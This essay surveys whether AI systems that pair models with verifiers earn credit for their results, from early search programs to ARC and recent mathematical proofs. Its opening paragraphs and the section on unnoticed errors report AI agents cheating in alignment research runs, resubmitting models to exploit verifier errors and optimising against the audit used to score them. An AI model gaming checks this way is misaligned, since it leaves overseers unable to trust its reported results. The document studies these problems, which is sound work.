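The trained models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general abilities did not rule out these methods because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, a form of repeated sampling that exploits the verifier's errors. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

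In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours of work and with 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, close to the released model's 72%. However, Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that same audit.

### Choosing between research proposals

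Nobody can score a research proposal automatically, because its value depends on results that don't exist yet. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, used experienced researchers' opinions instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The researchers' initial preferences matched those of their colleagues 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that another expert would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

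Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the labels 60% of the time. The other models scored about 41% or higher, and none was clearly different from chance. With 92 pairs, each score has a standard error of about five points, so modest differences between models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

A judge that is right 60% of the time is not much use for picking the best of many ideas. In a knockout tournament of 16 proposals, the best one has to win four rounds. It would win the tournament 13% of the time if the judge were right in 60% of comparisons and 35% of the time if the judge were right in 77%, compared with 6% if coin tosses decided each round. Its chances would probably be lower in a real tournament, because TASTE left out close comparisons.

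Some of the models' errors look correctable. The order in which the models saw the two proposals affected their choices. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs written for the same question. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but most of the models tested gained little or nothing from doing so.

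Even people can reach only a low score on the benchmark. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time and information to form a considered opinion. No one carried out the proposed projects, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally have been right. Still, the same companies' models were solving open problems in mathematics that summer. If that skill had carried over fully to judging research, the models' agreement with the experts should have been closer to the experts' agreement with each other.

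### When errors go unnoticed

A model with poor judgment can do harm even without trying to deceive anyone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a dangerous new model is safe. On tasks that people can't supervise well, both the agents' work and human review of it will contain undetected errors.

Running many studies may add little assurance if they share a mistake. Suppose ten studies find a model safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If every error comes from one faulty assumption shared by all ten, the chance is 20%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that errors are likely to overlap because the AI agents share training and data, the studies share methods, and the human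 reviewers share biases. Human research has the same weaknesses, but a field that relies on copies of one model has fewer independent opinions to catch errors.

Supervision was already difficult in three trial runs at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, described in dense jargon, and that researchers who read the records often misunderstood them. The scores the agents were told to improve often failed to reflect the purpose of the research. In some runs the agents openly cheated, and the researchers found it hard to predict which ones.

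### Forecasts that depend on transfer

Early in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason.

Patel accepts that AI has advanced most in the easily checked parts of mathematics, and quotes Ord's view that there is "very little evidence that they [AI systems] can ask powerful questions". But Patel thinks AI research depends less on such questions. Mathematicians want understanding, and settling conjectures is only a means to it, whereas an AI company wants a recipe that trains a better model and can measure whether it has one.

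This argument depends on AI becoming good at AI research, and on the resulting discoveries improving models at everything else. Skill at proofs doesn't have to turn into skill at law or management. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers invented for translation and later found worked well for images and many other tasks. Patel grants that current models are narrow, and says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit the podcast's videos.

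Cindy Wu objected on X that somebody first has to define a score that a model can't exploit, and that turning vague goals into measurable ones is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replied that the score could be how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Researchers have used the first to guide their work for years. But games and mathematics are checkable, so progress on those two measures would do little to answer Wu's objection.

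The evidence on whether AI can do AI research is mixed. Patel cites METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress on well-scoped tasks at twice the rate of a year earlier, and that most of the increase was probably due to its use of AI. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents could test their ideas by running experiments, so the shortfall was not due to the lack of a way to check their work. Owen and Bye's results are early and based on a single human invention.

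In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees about a 20% chance of an explosive improvement that takes AI past every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of that improvement before 2029 above 50%.

Erdil mainly doubts that better software alone can sustain such an explosion. With a fixed supply of computing power and little new real-world data, AI would have to keep finding large gains in efficiency, each helping it to find the next. Erdil sees too little evidence that this would continue for long. That doubt would remain even if every result in AI research were easy to check, because running the experiments would still require computing power.

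Some of Erdil's earlier reasons were closer to the argument against transfer. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil considered common sense, physical tasks and acting independently over long periods harder for AI than mathematics and programming. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil also admitted to having been too pessimistic about mathematics. The other abilities may still be harder, but that mistake is a reason to be less confident about how long they will take.

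Partial transfer would also make progress slower than Patel expects, but faster than it would be with no transfer. If checkable work takes up half of a research project's time and AI does it ten times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times faster. If AI also makes the other half twice as fast, the project becomes 3.3 times faster. Small improvements in judgment can therefore matter more than further gains on tasks AI already does quickly.

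## Generate-and-test in early AI and the charge of brute force

The complaint that a system solved a problem only by trying a great many answers is nearly as old as AI. Some of the first AI programs worked by generating candidate answers and testing them, and their designers already knew that they could not try every possible answer.

### The Logic Theorist and the British Museum

In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

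A computer could in principle find such proofs without guidance. It would start from the axioms, apply every rule of logic in every possible way, and list all the one-step proofs, then all the two-step proofs, and so on until it reached the theorem. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the joke that monkeys at typewriters would eventually produce every book in the museum. The method finds any proof that exists, but it may take longer than the age of the universe.

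The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem instead. To prove B, it looked for a known result of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. It also compared formulas on simple features, such as the number of different variables, and skipped those that differed too much from its goal. Rules of thumb like these are called heuristics.

Suppose that a proof takes ten steps and there are ten choices at each. That makes 10^10, or ten billion, possible paths. A guide that leaves only two choices at each step reduces them to 2^10, or 1,024. But the number still grows exponentially with the length of the proof:

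| Steps | Paths with 10 choices at each step | Paths with 2 choices at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 billion | 1,024 |
| 20 | 10^20 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 10^40 | about 1.1 trillion |

At a million paths a second, the guided search takes one second for 20 steps and nearly 13 days for 40. The unguided search takes about three million years for 20 steps. Faster hardware helps the unguided search very little, because a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time.

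A heuristic can discard the correct path. If only one path is correct and the heuristic keeps the correct choice 95% of the time at each of ten steps, that path survives only about 60% of the time. Heuristics make the search faster, but they lose the British Museum algorithm's guarantee of eventually finding a solution.

### DENDRAL

DENDRAL, begun at Stanford in 1965, applied the method to a practical problem in chemistry. A chemist often knows which atoms a molecule contains but not how they are connected. One source of evidence is a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into fragments and sorts the fragments by mass. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, describe how their program used this evidence in a cycle of three stages:

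1. **Plan.** Rules obtained from expert chemists link features of the spectrum to parts of the molecule. The planner uses them to list structures that the answer must contain or must not contain.
2. **Generate.** An algorithm lists every arrangement of the atoms that fits those constraints, each exactly once.
3. **Test.** A partial theory of mass spectrometry predicts how each candidate would break up. The program compares the prediction with the real spectrum, rejects poor matches and ranks the rest.

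All three stages used chemical knowledge. The generator needed only the rules for how many bonds each kind of atom can form, while the planner and the tester needed a specialist's knowledge of how molecules break. Applying all of the specialist knowledge during planning would have saved work, but the theory could usually make predictions only about a complete molecule.

In a worked example, a chemist gives the generator a molecule's formula, C12H14O, and nine other facts, such as the presence of a five-membered ring. The program first finds 18 outlines, in which single symbols stand for groups of atoms, then expands them into 47 complete structures. The chemist would then need more evidence or good judgement to choose among them.

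When the chemist Carl Djerassi first saw the program, he noticed "how stupid" it was. The developers then asked what he knew about the problem that was missing from the program, and one of his colleagues worked with them almost daily to write such knowledge as rules. Lindsay and colleagues concluded that competence in both people and machines comes mainly from specific knowledge, and that even a simple method of reasoning is enough to use it.

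### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, drew a much less flattering conclusion from the same facts. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him for an outsider's view of AI. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he named "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion" as one general cause of the field's disappointments. He meant the growth shown in the table above, which had caused programs for proving theorems by general logical methods to fail.

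Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, and he praised DENDRAL. But he defined a heuristic as stored human knowledge, so he credited the intelligence of a program that depended on heuristics to its programmers. Chess programs then played like good club amateurs, and he wrote of their play that "the intelligence contribution is human", with the computer adding speed and reliability. If he was right, AI researchers could build either a general program that failed on hard problems or a successful one that relied on human intelligence.

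John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion "from the beginning" and that a heuristic normally meant any device for reducing it. Lighthill had placed the human contribution to chess programs in the formula for judging positions, but McCarthy pointed to experiments showing that choosing which moves to examine mattered even more. McCarthy had a £250 bet that depended on better chess programs by 1978, which he lost. He was right that researchers had recognised the explosion early, but a heuristic that leaves two choices at each step only postpones it.

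The second half of Lighthill's argument is weaker, because human experts also get most of their knowledge from other people, and we don't usually credit a chemist's work to the chemist's teachers. The objection would be stronger if programs could never acquire such knowledge themselves, and in 1973 they mostly could not.

### Dreyfus on what experts do

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that search was the wrong description of expert thought, however good the heuristics. In 1965 he examined a chess player's spoken account of choosing a move. The player first notices that an enemy rook is undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and only then works through possible moves and replies, which he called "counting out". Computers could count out, but he argued that zeroing in depended on a sense of the whole board and was not a search.

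Dreyfus rejected the objection that the player searches unconsciously before noticing the rook. He argued that if unconscious counting were fast and accurate, the player would have no reason to switch to slow, conscious counting halfway through. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions per move. Dreyfus thought this explained why early programs did well on simple games and then stalled.

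Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could work merely because he could not imagine how one would. This is a good objection to the claim that machines could never zero in, but it does not address the observation that the programs of the time failed to do so.

### Deep Blue

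In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. Reports usually gave its speed as 200 million positions a second. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by its builders, says the machine came close to that speed in quiet positions and averaged 126 million positions a second over the longer searches of the match.

On The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer the next day, Dreyfus attributed the result to "brute force meaningless calculation". The philosopher Daniel Dennett accused him of moving the goalposts and said, "It's the performance that counts." Kasparov's adviser Frederic Friedel reported that Kasparov largely agreed with Dennett. By Friedel's account, people would call the play intelligent if a curtain hid the opponent, and would call it number crunching only after finding a box behind the curtain.

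Dreyfus was willing to judge AI by its performance, but only if that performance extended beyond chess. A chess program works in a closed world with fixed rules, whereas people deal with situations in which they must first work out what is relevant. He and Dennett disagreed less than they seemed to, since Dennett also thought chess was a sideline and was working on a robot at MIT.

A 1997 commentary on the Washington Examiner's site denied that Deep Blue's calculation was artificial intelligence, because AI meant getting machines to imitate human thinking. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) rejected that argument. He wrote that any explanation of intelligence must break intelligent behaviour into smaller steps that, like the firing of a single neuron, are not intelligent themselves. He imagined a grandmaster whose skill consists largely of comparing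 the board with 10,000 remembered positions. People call this insight because the grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons, but a computer doing the same thing would seem to be searching blindly. McDermott compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that aeroplanes fly because they don't flap their wings. He still considered Deep Blue unintelligent overall, since it could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

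The other dispute was about whether brute force had won the match. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credited "brute calculating ability". Toshinori Munakata and Herbert Simon, who had co-written the Logic Theorist four decades earlier, disagreed in the same article. Deep Blue's speed had roughly doubled since it lost to Kasparov in 1996. It still had to follow four or five moves from each position after discarding the rest, so the extra speed let it look less than half a move further ahead, counting each player's move separately. Simon and Munakata thought this far too little to explain how much better it played, and credited improved chess knowledge.

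The account by Deep Blue's builders suggests that the program depended on chess knowledge as well as search. After the 1996 match, Campbell and colleagues decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the following year on the formula for judging positions, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. However, knowledge alone would not have been enough. Simon and Munakata estimated that Deep Blue examined 18 billion positions in three minutes, while a human player almost never considers more than 1,000 lines of play.

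### AlphaGo and the bitter lesson

This approach worked poorly for the board game Go. Go has about 10^171 possible positions, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), and even professionals struggle to say what makes a position good, so programmers could not write a formula like Deep Blue's. Programs that judged positions by playing out random games reached amateur strength and then stalled, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

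AlphaGo learned how to guide its search instead of relying on guidance written by programmers. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes two networks that it used. One, trained on 160,000 games by strong players and then on games against itself, suggested promising moves. The other, trained on 30 million positions from self-play, estimated who was winning. The program followed the suggested moves and evaluated the positions it reached by combining the second network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. It then used these evaluations to decide where to search next. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, less than a thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

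DeepMind's paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, reports that even without looking ahead, the networks matched the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of random games. Choosing moves this way resembles what Dreyfus had called zeroing in. He was right that strong play needed something besides counting out, but a machine could learn it.

AlphaGo also weakened Lighthill's argument, though it first learned from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone and learned entirely by playing itself. It won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee.

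In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that building human knowledge into programs helps at first, but general methods that use more computation work better in the long run. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. In his view, researchers who had dismissed Deep Blue's search as brute force were resisting this lesson.

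AlphaGo Zero fits Sutton's argument well, but Deep Blue fits it less well because its builders put so much work into adding chess knowledge by hand. Like Wei's verifier's law, the argument works best where trials are quick and need few resources, as they are in Go but were not in DENDRAL's chemistry.

### Knowledge as guessing and checking

Another tradition holds generate-and-test in higher regard. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that every real gain in knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention. This process requires a way to produce variations, a consistent standard for selecting among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. "Blind" means that nobody knows in advance which variations will succeed, since anyone who did would already have the knowledge being sought. The variations need not be equally likely.

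People do not try everything, because they have shortcuts to guide them, and Campbell argued that these shortcuts are themselves the results of earlier trial and selection. An animal that can see a wall does not have to bump into it, but its eyes evolved through a long series of variations, most of which failed. This argument makes the theory hard to refute, since its defenders can attribute any successful shortcut to earlier selection, but it does explain how shortcuts could arise without anyone designing them.

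Karl Popper described science in similar terms. Scientists propose bold conjectures and try to refute them, and knowledge grows as they eliminate the false ones. Popper thought an amoeba and Einstein used the same method, except that Einstein could criticise his theories and discard the bad ones instead of dying from his errors. Popper also denied that passing tests proves a theory true, much as passing a few unit tests does not prove a program correct.

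If Campbell and Popper are right, guessing and checking does not distinguish a machine from a scientist, though the quality of their guesses can still differ.

### Counting the candidates

A fair way to test the charge of brute force is to compare the number of candidates a system tried with the number that blind guessing would need. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, so a thief who opens it after 5,000 tries has used brute force, while one who listens to the mechanism and needs 20 tries has not. If a problem has many acceptable answers, blind guessing needs fewer attempts, roughly the number of possible answers divided by the number of acceptable ones.

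Deep Blue is a borderline case. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking 12 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, gives about 3 × 10^18 lines of play. At its average speed, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, or one for every 150 million of those lines. Its search was more thorough than this ratio suggests, because it could safely skip many of the other lines. Once one reply shows that a move loses the queen for nothing, the program doesn't need to examine the other replies.

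AlphaCode's million programs per problem are a tiny sample of the possible programs. Even if each token had only ten options, there would be 10^100 programs of 100 tokens.

A low count shows that something guided the search, but not what. The guidance may have come from a programmer's rules, from practice, or from having seen the answer before.

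## How sceptics have credited systems that include a verifier

Lighthill credited programmers for what chess programs did, and Dreyfus attributed Deep Blue's win to brute force. When a language model works with a checker, critics can similarly credit the model, the checker or the combination. Each choice can be reasonable if the critic treats failures the same way as successes. Crediting the whole system when it succeeds but blaming only the model when it fails is inconsistent, unless there is evidence that the model was at fault. Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake, crediting the model for what a system achieves and blaming the prompt or the tools for what it gets wrong.

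### Plans and a sound checker

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University works on automated planning, the task of finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves, but are a good source of ideas for other software to check.

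One of their tests was Blocks World, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. Given one solved example, GPT-4 produced a correct plan for 34% of 600 problems. When the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names but kept the structure of the problems the same, its score fell to 4%. Changing the names doesn't affect a conventional planning program, so the researchers concluded that the models were mostly recalling similar plans rather than working them out.

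Their remedy, LLM-Modulo, is a generate-and-test loop:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. The model converts the plan into the format that each checker needs.
3. "Hard" critics check whether the plan would work. For Blocks World this is VAL, a program that checks plans against a formal description of the possible actions. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style, and can themselves be language models.
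4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again.

People help to describe the problem but don't give the model feedback on its answers, because someone who knew the right answer could steer the model towards it by choosing when to object. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic in a similar way, by reading its questioner's reactions.

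With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the success rate rose to 82% in Blocks World and 70% in Logistics, a set of delivery problems. If the model had a 34% chance of solving any Blocks World problem on each independent attempt, 15 attempts would have solved 99.8% of them, so the loop evidently left many of the hardest problems unsolved. On the renamed version, the success rate reached only about 10% because the model rarely proposed a plan that VAL could accept.

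Kambhampati and colleagues credit the checker with guaranteeing that any accepted plan is correct, and the model with determining whether the system finds one. They also admit that conventional planners are far more efficient on problems those planners can handle. The case for using a language model rests on messier tasks, such as planning a trip from a traveller's description. On one travel benchmark, the best earlier methods using GPT-3.5-Turbo had succeeded 0.7% of the time. Ten rounds of criticism raised the success rate about sixfold, to only about 4%.

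This account treats success and failure alike, but later results have weakened its claim that models "can't plan". In September 2024, Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on the same problems. Without an outside checker, it solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocks World problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. The group called this a great improvement, but noted that the model did much worse on longer problems and could not guarantee a correct plan.

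Kambhampati has since argued that reasoning models succeed because of verifiers used in training, which in effect build their verdicts into the generator. This is a plausible description of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It also greatly narrows the original claim, which now applies mainly to models without such training, and the leading models all have it.

The claim that models cannot check their own work has also weakened. In the 2024 paper, GPT-4 did worse at colouring graphs when it criticised its own answers, because it rejected correct ones. Newer models tested by Stav and colleagues improved when they reviewed their answers to a similarly checkable problem.

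### Neural networks with symbolic software

Gary Marcus has argued since 2001 for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with software that follows explicit rules. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, July 2024), he welcomed Google DeepMind's olympiad silver medal as proof that the combination works. He thought language models would never be reliable in general use because they "literally can't sanity-check their own work", whereas Lean could check AlphaProof's work. His main reservation was that people had translated the problems into formal notation.

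The usual reply is that the neural network did the part nobody could program. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis themselves give evidence for this in *AlphaGeometry2*. Programs that prove geometry theorems from rules date from the late 1950s. They got stuck when a proof needed an extra line, circle or point that the problem did not mention, and for decades no one found a good way to choose one. DeepMind trained a language model to suggest these additions, and the old kind of prover could then finish the proof.

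Splitting the credit by percentage makes little sense here. Suppose a model alone solves 10% of problems, a prover alone solves 20%, and the two together solve 80%. Removing the model lowers the score by 60 points, and removing the prover lowers it by 70. These add up to 130 points, more than the 80 there are to divide, because each part is necessary for most of the successes.

Marcus has also applied the term "neurosymbolic" to more and more systems. In his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he included any model that runs Python code. He also described the repeated sampling and aggregation in reasoning models as borrowed from symbolic AI. In April 2026, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he added the coding agent Claude Code because its leaked source code contained a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points. He concluded that Claude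 Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the code. Almost any program that calls a language model contains if-then rules, so on this definition nearly every product is neurosymbolic, including the bad ones. Changing one part and keeping the rest is a better way to find out what made the difference, and the 2025 essay includes evidence of this kind. Reasoning models failed at the Towers of Hanoi with eight disks when researchers did not let them use code, and did much better when other researchers let them write a program. This supports Marcus's view that exact software helps, although the model still had to write the program.

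Changing the model can matter just as much. GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly broke into a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to break into. Both models could use ordinary hacking software, so access to symbolic tools cannot explain the difference.

Olympiad proofs in English are the hardest case for Marcus's neurosymbolic view. The Decoder presented the 2025 gold medals as a challenge to that view, because AlphaProof had relied on a formal language the year before and the new systems did not. Davis and Marcus replied in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that neither company had explained its method, and that the odd style of OpenAI's proofs suggested something other than a standard language model. That was a fair reply at the time, but a year later Claude Opus 5 wrote 24 proofs without tools and all 24 were accepted, though its developers may well have used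 symbolic checkers in training.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. The same article dismissed this as "pure fantasy", pointing out that AI had autonomously proved only one theorem of even middling importance, in 1996. Ten months after the article appeared, an OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture. One such result may not make a world-class mathematician, but Schmidt's prediction no longer seemed far-fetched.

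In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude's help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result truly amazing. He stressed that Alpöge had guided the system for months and that it relied on the proof checker Lean and its library of formal mathematics, which have no equivalent in medicine or business. He compared the 250,000-page proof to Deep Blue's chess victory, describing it as brute force that might not generalise.

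Marcus has been consistent in discounting human help, in both 2024 and 2026, and in saying that formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields. But he treated AlphaProof's use of Lean as a promising sign for AI in general, and the use of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis as a reason to expect little elsewhere. In October, he had written that OpenAI's mathematical results might be a step towards general intelligence or just "a clever leveraging of Lean".

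The clearest lapse is in the 2025 essay, which counts o3 with a code interpreter as a hybrid and credits the symbolic part for its better results, but blames the continuing errors of current systems on the neural approach. That may be right for many errors, such as invented facts, but the essay does not test which part caused them. If hybrids get credit for the successes of such products, they should also get blame for the failures.

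Timothy Gowers's group in Cambridge had been trying to build theorem provers by understanding how people find proofs. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) wrote that language models could clearly prove interesting theorems without the group's insights, which removed one of the main reasons for its work. He described this as swallowing Sutton's bitter lesson, but still thought the project was worthwhile as a way of understanding human mathematicians.

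### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC test in 2019 to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o, answering directly, got about 5% right.

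In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt raised this to 50% on the public test set. As *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* explains, the model wrote about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, and Greenblatt's software selected among them by running them on the example pairs. The examples are part of the puzzle, so this verifier needs no answer key, but it can accept wrong programs. If the largest shape is also the leftmost one in every example, a program that recolours the leftmost shape will pass even if the rule is to recolour the largest.

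Besides sampling repeatedly, Greenblatt wrote detailed prompts with worked examples and had the model revise some of its programs, and these additions contributed substantially to the 50%. GPT-4o did not solve the puzzles on its own, because a person had studied the test and devised the strategy, but the strategy would have achieved little with a model that could not write plausible programs. The phrase "with GPT-4o" in Greenblatt's title is therefore accurate, whereas "GPT-4o scores 50%" would not be.

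A related entry with 2,048 programs per puzzle scored 43%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, compared it to how OpenAI's o1 improved with more computation. It wrote that accuracy would keep rising with the logarithm of computation as long as the search had an external verifier containing the answer. This claim is too strong, because the generator must also be able to produce the answer, and the Pythia models never did so on programming contests.

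Chollet had already recommended searching for programs with a neural network as a guide, so Greenblatt's result suited his view. OpenAI's o3 was a harder case, since it wrote its reasoning in ordinary language. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results on 100 private puzzles:

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
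| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 335,000 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 57 million |

Both rows work out to about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the second run apparently made more attempts rather than longer ones. It used about 170 times as much computation as the first and halved the share of puzzles o3 got wrong. Each additional puzzle solved cost about $38,000, while a person would have charged roughly $5 per puzzle.

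Chollet denied that o3's result came merely from brute force, because most of its improvement over GPT-4o appeared with six samples. He called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that everyone would have to revise their intuitions about AI. But he did not consider o3 a general intelligence, because even with 1,024 samples it failed to solve about 9% of the public puzzles, which people find straightforward.

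Chollet suggested that o3 succeeded by searching through possible chains of reasoning, probably with a second model to judge them. He acknowledged that this was speculation, but still concluded that "architecture is everything" and that more computation could not have produced such results from GPT-4. The first conclusion was premature because OpenAI had not disclosed o3's architecture. Greenblatt's experiment casts doubt on the second, since it suggests that a lot of computation could take a GPT-4-class model much of the way to such results, at least with a program runner and a carefully designed method.

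Chollet applies one standard to success and failure, crediting the same o3 system for the puzzles it solved and faulting it for those it missed. He also made a testable prediction that o3 might score below 30% on the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, even with heavy computation. The version of o3 that OpenAI released, which was not the one in the table, scored about 3% on it.

Later models did far better. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the original test for about $12 a puzzle, roughly 1/390 of the cost of o3's 1,024-sample run. By February 2026, a version of Google's Gemini 3 had scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. These results make it hard to argue that the ability to adapt to new tasks still depends on thousands of samples. They are consistent with Chollet's view that early language models lacked this ability, since he thinks reasoning models work differently.

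His proposed sign of general intelligence is that people can no longer design tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion allows a new test whenever AI passes the old one, which is a reasonable way to look for remaining weaknesses as long as each solved test still counts as progress.

### Cost and imperfect checks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue on more practical grounds that every score should be reported with its cost, because a developer can raise a score by paying for more model calls. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), they and their colleagues compared elaborate coding agents on HumanEval with simple methods, such as trying again whenever a program failed the example tests. The simple methods did about as well, and one elaborate agent cost more than 50 times as much as one of the simple methods.

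This argument easily passes the consistency test because it counts the whole system's successes along with the cost of all its attempts. By the same reasoning, AI would also get credit when several calls to a cheap model beat one call to an expensive one.

However, objections based on cost quickly become outdated. Sceptics who dismissed o3's ARC score in 2024 because it cost $4,560 per puzzle could no longer make that argument a year later. Their other objection, that false positives limit how much repeated sampling can improve results, does not depend on price.

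### When solving is not the goal

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, raised a different kind of objection in a joint statement, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields, and they do not attribute this to Lean, brute force or human help. They object that AI companies have made solving problems their target, when it is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

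The medallists describe famous problems as landmarks. Solving one used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would simplify over the years until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts will interrupt this process. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that mathematicians had so far learned little from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. James Maynard, one of the 25, found it hard to extract any human understanding from the proof.

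A Lean check shows whether a proof is correct but not whether anyone learns from it, so it cannot be used to settle this dispute. There is no quick automatic test for understanding, so a company cannot generate a thousand explanations and keep the one that passes.

Mathematicians made the same complaint as the medallists about the four-colour theorem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check a long list of cases that no one could work through by hand. This is a reason to doubt that the medallists changed the goal once machines had reached it. It also makes sense to stop using a proxy when it no longer tracks what it stood for. If people could solve famous problems only by finding new ideas, a solution was good evidence of new ideas, but it may not be when a machine finds the solution another way.

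The statement is less convincing about what mathematicians have valued in the past. The Fields Medal has often rewarded the solution of a famous problem. Maryna Viazovska, who signed the statement, won it for finding the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions, though her proof was also admired for its ideas, so the award fits both views. Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign, says that some mathematicians have always solved problems to gain understanding, while others, including him, seek understanding largely to solve problems.

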